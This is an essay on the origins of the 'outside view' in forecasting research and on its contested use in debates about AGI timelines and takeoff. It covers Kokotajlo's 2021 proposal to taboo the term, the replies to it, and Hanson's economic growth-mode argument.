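# What People Mean by "the Outside View" in Arguments about AI

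## What the outside view originally meant, and what else the name now covers

Forecasters who take the outside view set aside the details of the case in hand and predict from how a group of similar past cases turned out. The group is called the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. Forecasters who take the inside view predict from the case itself, using details such as the plan, the people involved, and the foreseeable obstacles. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, while studying why people underestimate how long their projects will take.

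People who argue about the future of AI began using the term around 2008 and now use it for several different inferences. Someone who says that a catastrophe from AI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have tallied the outcomes of past technologies, extended a trend line, adopted the opinion of most economists, or simply found the idea hard to believe. The research behind the original method covers only some of these inferences.

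### Kahneman's textbook

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he came upon the idea. He had persuaded officials in the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the curriculum and a textbook. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. All the estimates were between one and a half and two and a half years.

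He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how this team compared, he put it a little below average. Minutes earlier Fox had shared the group's optimism, because he had not thought to apply what he knew about other teams to his own.

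The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later. The ministry's enthusiasm had faded by then, and no school ever used the book.

Kahneman explains that he and his colleagues had extrapolated from the two chapters they had written, which were the easy ones, at a time when everybody was keen. They could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic delays to come. Fox's figures already reflected such problems because the other teams had faced their own. Kahneman calls the match between Fox's seven to ten years and the actual eight "surely a fluke", not evidence for the method. Fox was recalling a handful of teams from memory. Kahneman does claim that a well-chosen reference class gives a forecaster a rough idea of where the answer lies, and that this can be enough to show that an inside-view estimate is hopeless.

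### From the story to a procedure

Kahneman and Tversky set out the theory in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency that they published in a journal two years later. They distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is weak. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is improbable, but the chance of at least one is high, and people intuitively judge that combined chance badly. A forecaster who asks how long similar buildings usually take avoids this problem, because they don't have to guess which mishap will occur.

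Kahneman and Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches. Accounts differ on who coined the present names. Kahneman credits Tversky and himself, while his colleague Dan Lovallo recalls, in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, that he and Kahneman came up with them around 1993. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, published that year, contains the definition that later writers usually quote. It says that the outside view essentially ignores the details of the case, makes no attempt to forecast how the project will unfold, and relies on the statistics of cases that resemble the present one in relevant respects. The forecaster must decide which respects are relevant, and most of the quarrels about applying the outside view to AI start with that decision.

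Estimating from a reference class in this way also goes by the name of reference class forecasting. The 1977 report has five steps, with a publisher's forecast of a book's sales as the example:

1. Choose the reference class. It might be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. A wide class supplies more data and a looser resemblance.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes. Suppose that books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average.
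3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such guesses predict results, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. If the publisher could say which of two manuscripts will sell better in 80 percent of pairs, a crude value for ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
5. Pull the guess toward the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

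If ρ is zero, the forecast is the class average, and if ρ is one, it is the original guess. So the forecast can still use the details of the case, with a weight that depends on how good people have proved to be at judging them. If nobody has a track record on a question, the forecaster has to guess ρ as well.

(Readers who look up the popular version of 2003 should know that its arithmetic differs. Collins, in *The outside view*, reproduces the film example from it, in which Lovallo and Kahneman start from a guess of $95 million, a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6, and arrive at $62 million. The 1977 rule gives $73 million. The 2003 formula uses the correlation as the size of the pull toward the average, so a perfect forecaster would have to throw her own estimate away.)

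Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically evaluated the procedure, and they promised only "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions". They also thought that many problems are essentially unique, with little or no distributional information to go on, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. The arrival date of AGI, meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, looks much like the leukemia case. Kahneman and Tversky suggested getting around some of these difficulties by predicting a different quantity. Two development projects in different technologies may have incomparable costs, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets can still form a class.

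### What the evidence tested

The laboratory work is about everyday tasks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, had students predict when they would finish academic and other jobs. In the best-known experiment, 37 psychology students predicted when they would complete their honors theses. According to Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, the students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70 percent were late, even though they were asked toward the end of the year. Buehler and his colleagues found that people make this mistake about themselves but not about others, and that they explain away their own past delays. These experiments are good evidence that inside-view predictions err in a predictable direction on familiar tasks, but weaker evidence that the outside view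 is the remedy. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended that remedy without reservation for tasks broadly similar to a class of earlier projects, telling readers to ignore their special reasons for expecting to be quick.

Large construction projects come closest to meeting it. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg (2005) compared budgets at the time of the decision to build with final costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries over 70 years, and found that nine in ten went over budget.

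| Kind of project | Average overrun | Spread (standard deviation) | Number studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |

The overruns did not shrink in seven decades, so they are stable enough to serve as a base rate. Their spread is enormous, however, so the average is a poor guide to any one bridge. The three types also differ enough that Flyvbjerg treats each as its own class, and a planner who lumped them together would get the wrong correction for rail. Honest optimism is only part of the cause. Flyvbjerg (2013), *Delusions of Success*, a comment first published in 2003, objects that Lovallo and Kahneman underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A reference class can correct for cooking too, provided that the next promoter has much the same incentives as the last. *From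 Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first application to a real project, the planning of a tram line in Edinburgh, and its endorsement by the American Planning Association in 2005.

Support from outside construction comes mainly from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each with 100 to 150 questions such as "Will Russia test an ICBM by this date?" The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to either a training module of less than an hour or no training. The analysis covered between 213 and 399 active forecasters a year. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a person gives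 and what happens, where lower is better. Trained forecasters did 6 to 12 percent better than untrained ones, depending on the year.

It is harder to say how much of that gain came from the outside view, because the module taught comparison classes (another name for reference classes) alongside historical trends, averaging, statistical models and common biases. In the fourth year the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts for which they ticked comparison classes had an average standardized score of 0.17, against 0.49 for forecasts from the untrained group (lower is better). Comparison classes were also the only one of ten principles with a statistically significant link to better accuracy. But the forecasters chose what to tick, so good forecasters may have ticked that box more often. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding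 that the other principles had no effect.

People who quote this study seldom mention that in its first year, one group took a different course, on scenarios, which taught them to question assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine best and worst cases. This course was close to a lesson in the inside view, and it improved scores by 11 percent, against 10 percent for the course that included comparison classes. The difference was not significant, so disciplined thinking about causes seems to have helped about as much as base rates did.

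The tournaments lasted about nine months each, so the questions behind these scores were resolved within months. Chang and colleagues fairly argue that comparison classes helped even with events that sceptics regard as unique, such as a Greek exit from the eurozone. Still, defaults, treaties and missile tests have happened many times, and no tournament of this length can test a forecast thirty years out. Training was also only one reason the project beat the simple average of the crowd. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) also credit teams, prediction markets, the grouping of the best performers together as "super forecasters", and the algorithms that combined everyone's estimates.

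### Tetlock's fuller advice

*Superforecasting*, the book that Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, recommends more steps than the slogan people took from this work, "Start with the outside view, then adjust." A forecaster first breaks the question into pieces that are easier to estimate. She looks for a base rate for each piece and, if possible, for the whole question, then adjusts cautiously for the particulars. Next she seeks out other perspectives, including other ways of breaking up the question, and repeats the process until more effort is no longer worthwhile. She then combines the results into a final number.

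Breaking a question into parts is inside-view work, because it requires a picture of how the parts fit together. To forecast whether a government will fall this year, a forecaster might ask how often such coalitions lose a partner and how often they survive the loss. She can find a base rate for each only after she has worked out how such a government could fall. Tetlock's method therefore alternates between the two views, whereas people forecasting AI often form one "outside" number and one "inside" number and combine them by intuition.

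### Other moves that share the name

LessWrong is a discussion forum where much of the argument about AI takes place. Its wiki entry *inside outside view* gives the original definition, with a note that the meaning may have expanded. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, listed the newer uses in 2021, and five of them recur in disputes about AI.

An analogy is an argument from one or a few past cases, such as "Factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, so they will take decades to reorganize around AI." It works if the features the two cases share produced the outcome, but a single case doesn't provide a range of results to check that against. Collins reports that Lovallo and colleagues, in a 2012 study of private equity investments, found that a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. People disagree about where a loose reference class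 ends and an analogy begins.

Trend extrapolation continues a measured series into the future. A forecaster might plot the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete and extend the line to the date when it reaches a month of work. This assumes that whatever has driven the series will keep driving it at the same pace until then. Originally, this method often counted as the inside view. Flyvbjerg and colleagues listed "extrapolating current trends" as typical of the inside view, and Kahneman's team used it to reach their two-year estimate. The Good Judgment Project's first course taught trends and comparison classes as separate principles. A trend can be supported by a reference class if somebody has collected many such series and counted how often they continued.

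A generic prior is a starting probability that a person assigns before looking at the details. Someone might give AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given decade, because ambitious technical goals usually take a long time to reach, before considering what current systems can do. The number may come from a reference class, a mathematical rule or intuition. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished distributional data, which are defined by their subject matter, from a prior, which is whatever one believes before the next piece of evidence. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) accept that people can still express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them where no reference class exists. A generic prior helps only if the rule behind it suits the question and the forecaster is willing to revise it when evidence comes in.

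Deference means adopting a view, wholly or partly, because other people hold it. A minister who takes the median answer in a survey of AI researchers as her own date for AGI is deferring. For her date to be reliable, the researchers must be better judges of such questions than she is, and they must not simply be copying one another. Deference would have failed in the textbook story, where everyone in the room, including Fox, the expert, wrongly estimated about two years. Fox's memories of other teams were useful, but his own estimate was as poor as the rest.

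The anti-weirdness heuristic is the practice of lowering one's confidence in a claim because it sounds strange. Someone uses it when they dismiss the idea that AI could kill everyone because it resembles the plot of a film. The heuristic is sound to the extent that strange-sounding claims of that kind are false more often than ordinary ones, and that the feeling of strangeness picks out the improbable ones. Someone could turn it into reference class forecasting by collecting old predictions that seemed absurd and counting how many came true. Without such a count, they have only the feeling to go on, and new claims can sound strange even when they are true.

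## The 2021 proposal to stop using the term

On 17 June 2021, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked people who argue about AI to stop using the phrase. The post appeared on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published the same text. On LessWrong, to taboo a word means to stop using it for a time and say what one means instead. Kokotajlo wanted people to drop "outside view" permanently, along with "inside view".

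Two years before his 2021 post, Kokotajlo wrote a long summary of *Superforecasting* and the research behind it, in which he urged readers to use the outside view far more than comes naturally. The 2021 post opens with a remark somebody had made to him, that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it), so anyone who wants to understand one must rely on outside-view considerations. Kokotajlo thought this was "exactly backwards". If people had lived through many takeoffs, they could forecast the next one from how the others went, so he saw the lack of past cases as a reason to doubt the method.

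A LessWrong reader defended the remark, saying that without any past takeoffs, forecasters lack a trustworthy model of how one would go even more than they lack relevant reference classes. Kokotajlo answered that models often work in completely new cases, such as the first Moon landing. That is true, but the engineers behind the landing had tested engines and measured gravity many times, so they understood the parts well even though the whole was new. The disagreement is over whether anybody understands the parts of a takeoff nearly as well.

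### Two overlapping lists

Kokotajlo listed everything he could remember people describing as the outside view, and then did the same for the inside view. He worked from what he called "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people over two years. Several entries on one list have a near twin on the other:

| What people call the outside view | What people call the inside view |
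|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A detailed model of how the parts work together (a "gears-level" model) |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for why that trend is the right one |
| Deferring to many people, through surveys, markets or conventional wisdom | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| A prior, which may come from a reference class or from intuition | An intuition formed by imagining the case in detail |
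| Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Averaging several methods by feel ("foxy aggregation") | Having any model at all |
| Correcting for a bias, one's own or other people's | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive | Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive |

The model by Cotra, an AI researcher, estimates when enough computing power to train such a system will become affordable. Kokotajlo could see why it was on both lists. It looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating world output, and like an outside view compared with believing Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The other items on both lists are stranger. Deference counts as an inside or outside view depending on how many people one defers to. A trend counts as an outside view until the forecaster explains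 why she chose it, which any careful forecaster should do.

Kokotajlo granted that the entries in each list may have something in common. For example, priors sometimes come from reference classes, and even an intuitive prior could be unconscious pattern-matching against past cases. But he thought he could rearrange the entries into new pairs of lists that were at least as principled.

Kokotajlo also wrote that it felt as though only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, though nobody had counted. One LessWrong reader knew the phrase only as a name for reference classes and trends, which he regarded as the same thing, and asked whether the other uses were really common. Kokotajlo replied that many people he had talked to shared his experience, and that he had caught himself using the phrase in those other ways too.

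There is some written evidence that people group these things together. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a later catalogue of reasons for not worrying about AI, lists three different objections under the heading "Outside view". The first is that people who expect the world to change tremendously are usually wrong, which appeals to a reference class without counting cases. The second is that market prices don't reflect the imminent arrival of superhuman AI, which defers to investors. The third is that the danger sounds too much like fiction. So the uses on Kokotajlo's list do occur, but nobody knows how often.

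The phrase's meaning drifted even though LessWrong's own wiki entry gave the original one. Kokotajlo found it funny that he was still using the phrase loosely two years after reviewing the whole literature. Ordinary English may have contributed to the drift, since an "outside view" sounds like an outsider's view. One commenter had used the phrase for a therapy technique in which you ask what a wise and kind friend would advise. Kokotajlo liked the technique and suggested calling it "hypothetical friend".

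### Why he wanted the phrase gone

His first complaint was that when somebody calls something unlikely "on the outside view", he can't tell how they reached that conclusion or how good their reasons are. When he asks, some people have a reference class and a dataset, while others only mean that the claim sounds weird.

Kokotajlo also complained that people who use the phrase for methods other than reference class forecasting gain a respectability that the studies of reference class forecasting don't justify. His main example is bias correction. Someone notices that their friends are people who tend to get excited about AI, so they move their AGI forecast a few years later and call this taking the outside view. They have chosen the size of the correction by intuition, and they haven't asked whether other biases push the opposite way. Kahneman and Tversky had used a reference class to correct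 the bias. Kokotajlo thought that correcting by intuition could be reasonable, as long as nobody presents it as the tested method. He called "outside view" an applause light, meaning a phrase that wins approval whether or not the speaker has earned it.

Kokotajlo also objected to averaging "outside" and "inside" estimates by feel, with people including the inside ones only if they feel expert enough. People believe that Tetlock recommends this method. When a LessWrong reader asked how it differs from Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust, Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock's fuller method involves repeated rounds. He added that Tetlock tells everyone, expert or not, to adjust for the particulars of the case, and has evidence that experts do badly when they rely on their inside views.

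In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo ranked the alternatives. He put Tetlock's full procedure first, because some evidence and plausible arguments support it, and bare intuition last. He placed the recipe between them, level with any other way of dividing the methods into two groups and averaging across them. He suspected that the recipe beats intuition only because it makes people think about the case longer, and he knew of practically no evidence that dividing the methods into "outside" and "inside" adds anything. He said that he wasn't confident in the ranking and that he shouldn't have implied in the post that the recipe was bogus.

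The person Kokotajlo was answering had used the recipe a few months earlier to settle on a date for AGI. They replied that the division is useful because it lets a non-expert put most of the weight on the outside view. Kokotajlo agreed that non-experts should behave differently from experts, but described the difference in other terms. He said they should defer more, rely more on reference classes when they have good ones, and put less trust in their own models, intuitions and priors, and in reference classes that are really loose analogies. Deference and priors are both on the outside list, so a novice who moved toward "the outside view" would defer more, as he advised, but would also rely more on priors, which he advised against. I think this is his best argument, because it holds even if people rarely misuse the phrase.

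### Words to use instead

Kokotajlo considered asking people to return to the original meaning but decided against it. He later explained that policing how others use a word is hard, so it is easier to drop the word and name the method. He also wrote that he loved reference classes and trend extrapolation, and that every tool on both lists has its uses, even the anti-weirdness heuristic.

Much of his replacement vocabulary simply names the methods: reference class forecasting, analogy, trend extrapolation, deference, bias correction, subject-matter expertise, models. One of his sample sentences is "I'm deferring to the markets on this one." A listener who hears this knows to ask whether the markets are any good at this kind of question. If the speaker says "on the outside view, AGI is far off" instead, the listener has to guess what to ask.

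Other phrases on the list describe how a person arrived at a belief. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you deferred to nobody. For example, your independent impression might be that AGI is far away, although many people you respect disagree. "It seems to me" describes what you would believe if you also didn't correct for your own biases. Kokotajlo wanted people to admit when they were making a wild guess, and to keep "intuition" for a feeling that has stayed stable after a lot of thought. He thought people who mention a prior should ideally say where they got it, because "on priors" can be as vague as "on the outside view". He had a similar worry about "my model is", which he sometimes heard people use when they only meant "I think".

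### Garfinkel's defence

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued at length with Kokotajlo in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his experience, people who mention an outside view usually indicate which one, by pointing to the trend or the expert survey, and it is easy to ask those who don't. He said he might have supported tabooing the term if he had shared Kokotajlo's experience.

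He also thought that the lists had more in common than Kokotajlo acknowledged. He used "outside view" to mean statistical or reference-class-based reasoning, or reasoning with little logical deduction and no causal model of the subject. Most of the first list fits this definition. People who defer to experts assume that experts in a field are usually right about it, and people who extend a long-running trend assume that such trends seldom stop abruptly. Only averaging several methods seemed different to him.

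He used an example to fit the distrust of weird claims into the definition. A stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the US government can treat cancer with entangled particles and that politicians are hoarding them. You disbelieve it at once, without thinking about quantum mechanics or how well governments keep secrets, because weird claims on random flyers are almost always false. Such claims form a reference class of a sort, and it is a good one mostly because they appear on random flyers. "Weird claims that researchers make about their own field" is a different class, and few people have any idea how many of those turn out to be true. So the definition can explain why distrusting weird claims resembles reference class forecasting, but it can't show that the distrust is reliable when the claims are about AI.

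Kokotajlo similarly objected that Garfinkel's two definitions seemed quite different, and that if the phrase means what Tetlock studied, it shouldn't cover the anti-weirdness heuristic. Garfinkel conceded that Tetlock's forecasters almost never used that heuristic, since nobody would dismiss the possibility of a coup in Venezuela for sounding odd. But he still thought the tournaments were relevant. As he read them, people who reason about complicated events from their own causal models often do very badly, so even a fairly unreliable outside view can improve on their forecasts. He also observed that tournament forecasters coped with having many possible reference classes for every question, which suggests that the freedom to choose a class doesn't always ruin a forecast.

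Garfinkel believed that most intellectuals neglect this kind of reasoning, partly because it is unsatisfying and doesn't let them show off what they know. Kokotajlo said studies show that people sometimes neglect reference classes, but asked for evidence that they neglect everything else on the list. Garfinkel gave his reasons and noted that one could equally ask for evidence that people overrate these methods, but neither had evidence that covered the whole list.

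Garfinkel and Kokotajlo ended up agreeing on a good deal. Garfinkel imagined someone who takes a date for AGI from a survey of experts and defends it by saying that outside views beat inside views. He thought this would make for a horrible conversation, and that a good one would be about when to defer to experts and whether this is such a case. Kokotajlo agreed completely. But Garfinkel was happy to keep the phrase for rougher statements, such as that people who make political predictions don't use outside views enough. He regarded the taboo as "a linguistic solution to a methodological disagreement", and if people trust outside views too much, he would rather tell them so.

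Garfinkel did find fault with the word "the", because people speak of *the* outside view as though each question had only one, when several reference classes are usually available and give different answers. He admitted to having done this himself in a post about the future of democracy, and took up a suggestion by Michael Aird, another forum member, that people say "an outside view" instead.

### The insect argument

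Garfinkel gave an example where he thought people had neglected an outside view they needed. A few years earlier, he had often heard that AI systems had become roughly as intelligent as insects at about the time computers reached the processing power of insect brains. If so, human-level intelligence might arrive along with human-level computing power, which could be soon. He thought some people had moved their forecasts too far in response. The argument was vague about what "insect-level" meant, few people had checked it, and clever people had formed the same impression before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached approximately insect level in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the machines of his day in similar terms in *Mind Children*, and Rodney Brooks built a research programme in the 1990s on going from insect-level to human-level machines.

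Another commenter looked into the cases and wasn't persuaded. He suspected that Bostrom's "insect-level" was a quip meaning "pretty dumb", and he thought Bostrom's larger point, that early AI had failed because computers were too small, had held up better than mainstream opinion in the field. Garfinkel granted much of this. Moravec's remark was also brief, and though Brooks meant the comparison seriously, Garfinkel remembered him claiming only to have come close. Garfinkel concluded that the cases still gave reason to distrust the claim when it rested on loose impressions, but less reason as people studied it more carefully.

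This leaves at most three past cases, one of them possibly a joke, so in Kokotajlo's vocabulary Garfinkel's argument is an analogy. It was still useful because he named his cases, which let the other commenter go through them one at a time and let Garfinkel change his mind about each. They could not have done this if he had only said that the insect argument looked weak on the outside view. Garfinkel said that the term was handy shorthand here but "far from necessary".

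### Would people just change the label?

Yudkowsky agreed that people abuse the phrase, but he doubted that dropping it would help. He predicted that they would start calling whatever they do "reference class forecasting". They would still pick a class whose members give the answer they want, claim Tetlock's authority for it, and dismiss anyone who disagreed for using the inside view. He wanted to reserve the name for cases about as alike as repeated draws from the same bag, and to call everything looser an analogy.

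Kokotajlo added analogy to his list, with a note that the standard for a reference class should be much higher. He was more hopeful about the relabelling, because anyone who says "reference class" can be asked which class they mean and why it is the best one. Another commenter doubted that reference classes are more open to wishful thinking than other methods, and recommended being more careful and pointing out bad reasoning. That commenter also thought the campaign would fail because technical phrases always spread beyond their first meaning, and that new words might help for a few years at best.

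### Does a taboo mean a ban?

The post was popular, with 348 points on LessWrong. It also has three reviews, which readers wrote after they had had time to see what came of it. One, by Alex Altair, was negative. Altair had found the distinction between inside and outside views very helpful, and thought that remembering the outside view had often made his beliefs more accurate. He considered many of the uses on Kokotajlo's lists perfectly valid, and wondered whether Kokotajlo had heard some of the others from only one person. He also argued that people misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism" all the time, and nobody concludes that we should stop using those words.

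Altair also argued that Kokotajlo had misunderstood what tabooing is for. In the LessWrong essay that introduced the exercise, people set a word aside to remember why they formed the concept and to see whether they reason better with it broken into parts. They are then free to use the word again. Altair reported that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan, and that it had generally hurt the conversations in which he remembered hearing it. He would have preferred the post to advise people to pause before saying "outside view", consider whether something more specific would be better, and ask others what they mean by it.

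Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but still stood by the stronger one. Other people had told him that the slogan helped, so he asked Altair for examples and suggested that ideally someone would poll the community. He agreed that spelling things out every time would waste effort if "outside view" named a useful category and people shared an understanding of it, but he doubted both conditions. Altair accepted that a word can be so badly misused that it does more harm than good. They disagreed about how badly "outside view" was being misused, and both were judging from memory.

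Kokotajlo found it awkward to enforce the taboo. When an AI safety researcher named Evan wrote about his "inside view" reason for a project, Kokotajlo suggested "real reason" instead. Evan replied that he took the inside view to mean any method other than reference class forecasting, and that his inside view happened to be his real reason. Kokotajlo wrote that he regretted saying anything, and wished the community had invented new words rather than reusing Kahneman's. His correction still had a point, because experiments on people who underestimate how long their own projects will take give no reason to distrust Evan's motive for choosing his.

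Some readers welcomed Kokotajlo's post but kept the terms. One commenter thought that the outside list is about looking at patterns and the inside list is about looking at mechanisms, and that tracking the difference helps people see what an argument is meant to do. This commenter didn't take "outside" to mean better or scientifically proven, or to refer to one correct view. If everyone used the terms that way, Kokotajlo would have little to object to. Another reader noted that Kahneman and his co-authors do something similar in the book *Noise*, where they sometimes write of statistical and causal thinking.

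Another reader suggested that the term is relative. In a discussion of how a computer chip works, the outside view is the long-run trend in chip performance. In a discussion of whether world output will keep accelerating until it explodes, it is the argument that we are unlikely to be living at the most important moment in history. In both cases, the speaker turns to broader, less specific evidence. This explains why Cotra's model is on both lists, but it also means that nobody can tell what the phrase refers to without knowing the context. Like Kokotajlo, the reader concluded that it is usually best to name the specific thing.

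### What the later cases can test

By 2025 some LessWrong users treated the taboo as a site rule. That April, one author mentioned in passing that, on the outside view, interest rates would be very high if AGI were coming in 2030. A commenter told him that the site's standard was to avoid those words and explain one's evidence. The author replied that he had never relied on outside views, and that many readers had mistaken his vague references to them for a main part of his case. He also thought the phrase had become less common on the site over the past year or two. The exchange partly supports both sides. Because he had named interest rates, readers could see that he was relying on the market, as Garfinkel would expect, but they couldn't tell how much weight he put on it.

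Written arguments are better evidence than remembered conversations because anyone can reread them. The complaint that the term is opaque holds up where an opponent misunderstood which inference the speaker was making and would have argued about something else had they known. If the speaker laid out the data or the trend in full, the term did no harm of this kind.

It is harder to spot when a method gets credibility from research on other methods, because people rarely say where their confidence comes from. The clearest sign is someone citing Kahneman or Tetlock in support of a method that neither of them tested. Another test is to replace "outside view" with the name of the method and see whether the argument still looks as strong.

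The idea that each question has a single outside view causes problems when one side treats its own reference class as the default and expects everyone else to justify departing from it. Saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough to fix that. But two people can each say "an outside view", describe their reference classes precisely, and still disagree about which class AI belongs to, and neither Kokotajlo's vocabulary nor Garfinkel's would settle that dispute.

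## Economic growth modes and the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the outside view to forecast what advanced AI might do to the world. His blog post *Outside View of Singularity* opens with Kahneman and Lovallo's definition of the outside view. In it, Hanson complains that nearly everyone who wrote about a future "singularity" imagined in detail how it would happen. By a singularity he meant a sudden move to much faster economic growth. He thought a few had already happened, and he wanted to know what they implied about the next. Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog, replied almost immediately, and the two were still arguing about it in 2010.

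### The growth modes

Hanson had worked out the pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. He started from estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so economic historians estimate it from population. Most people lived near subsistence, so output grew roughly as fast as population.

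Hanson sees economic history as a series of very long periods, which he calls growth modes, in which output grew at a steady rate. Each ended when a new way of living grew far faster and took over the economy. The table gives the rounded figures from *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum. The doubling time for animal brains, a possible earlier mode, and the jump from brains to hunting come from the paper.

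| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | | 16 |
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | about 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson based his forecast on the assumption that the next jump would be similar in size to the earlier ones. In the magazine, he concluded that the world economy would soon double every week to every month. The table's figures give slower growth, since an economy that doubles every 15 years and speeds up by 60 to 250 times would double every three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range fits better with his estimate in the paper that industry's underlying doubling time is only 6.3 years.

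That estimate comes from his model of the transition between modes, which combined an old economy *x* and a new one *y* as (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two add up. A large *a* means an abrupt switch to whichever is bigger, and an *a* near zero means a slow transition. The best fit for *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming and helped it. On this fit, the industrial transition is so slow that industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020, and the 15-year doubling time that economists observe is a halfway stage in that transition. Each mode in the model grew about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump matches one of the three earlier jumps, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

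The timing of the next mode is less certain. If industry lasts for about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode is already overdue. If it lasts for as many as the growth of brains did, Hanson expected the change around 2075.

In the magazine article, Hanson also considered what could cause such a jump. An improvement to one sector would do little, because each sector is a small part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which was under 10 percent of American output. Labour, however, earns about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work might be enough. Hanson thought the most likely route was to copy human brains into computers. This part of the case is an inside view, since he reasons from how an economy works to what could speed it up, though he takes the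 size of the change from past jumps.

### Counting the cases

Hanson's series has 54 data points, but the forecast depends on the number of jumps, and human history has only two. Counting the growth of animal brains as a mode adds a third, although Hanson acknowledged that brain size doesn't measure economic output. In the magazine he suggested an even earlier era, the growth of the universe, and called both additions very speculative.

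Hanson also used only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. The study behind the older figure found only that genetic evidence did not rule out steady exponential growth over the period. The precise doubling time he gave for the hunting mode therefore rests on very few data points.

The choice of formula matters even more. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted the history about as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. But this version needed an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, which he found hard to interpret. It put the next doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. In an early message in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he gave a range of one month to four years. By 2004, in a passage that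 the economics site Econlib quoted, he was offering a "remarkably precise prediction" of seven to sixteen days, although no new jump in growth had occurred since 1998.

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting how much the world economy would grow in the next century. The four-curve model predicted a factor of 35, close to the true figure of 37, while the model he preferred predicted only 22. Both were forecasting the course of a mode that had already begun, which is easier than forecasting a new one. A fairer test uses the fitted figures to predict industry from the earlier modes. Someone who knew only the jumps from brains to hunting and from hunting to farming would have expected the economy to double every four to six years in the next mode. Hanson's fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, which is close to that range. The observed time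 is 15 years, but the forecast is still far closer to it than anyone in 1700 would have guessed from experience. However, this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because Hanson chose the modes and the formula knowing how industry turned out.

Other people see no modes in the same history. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis in which growth has sped up, on average, as the economy has grown. Hanson had tried a simple hyperbola, a curve of this general kind, and found that it fitted much worse than his modes and reached infinity in 2004. Someone who had modelled long-run growth, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate with such bad data.

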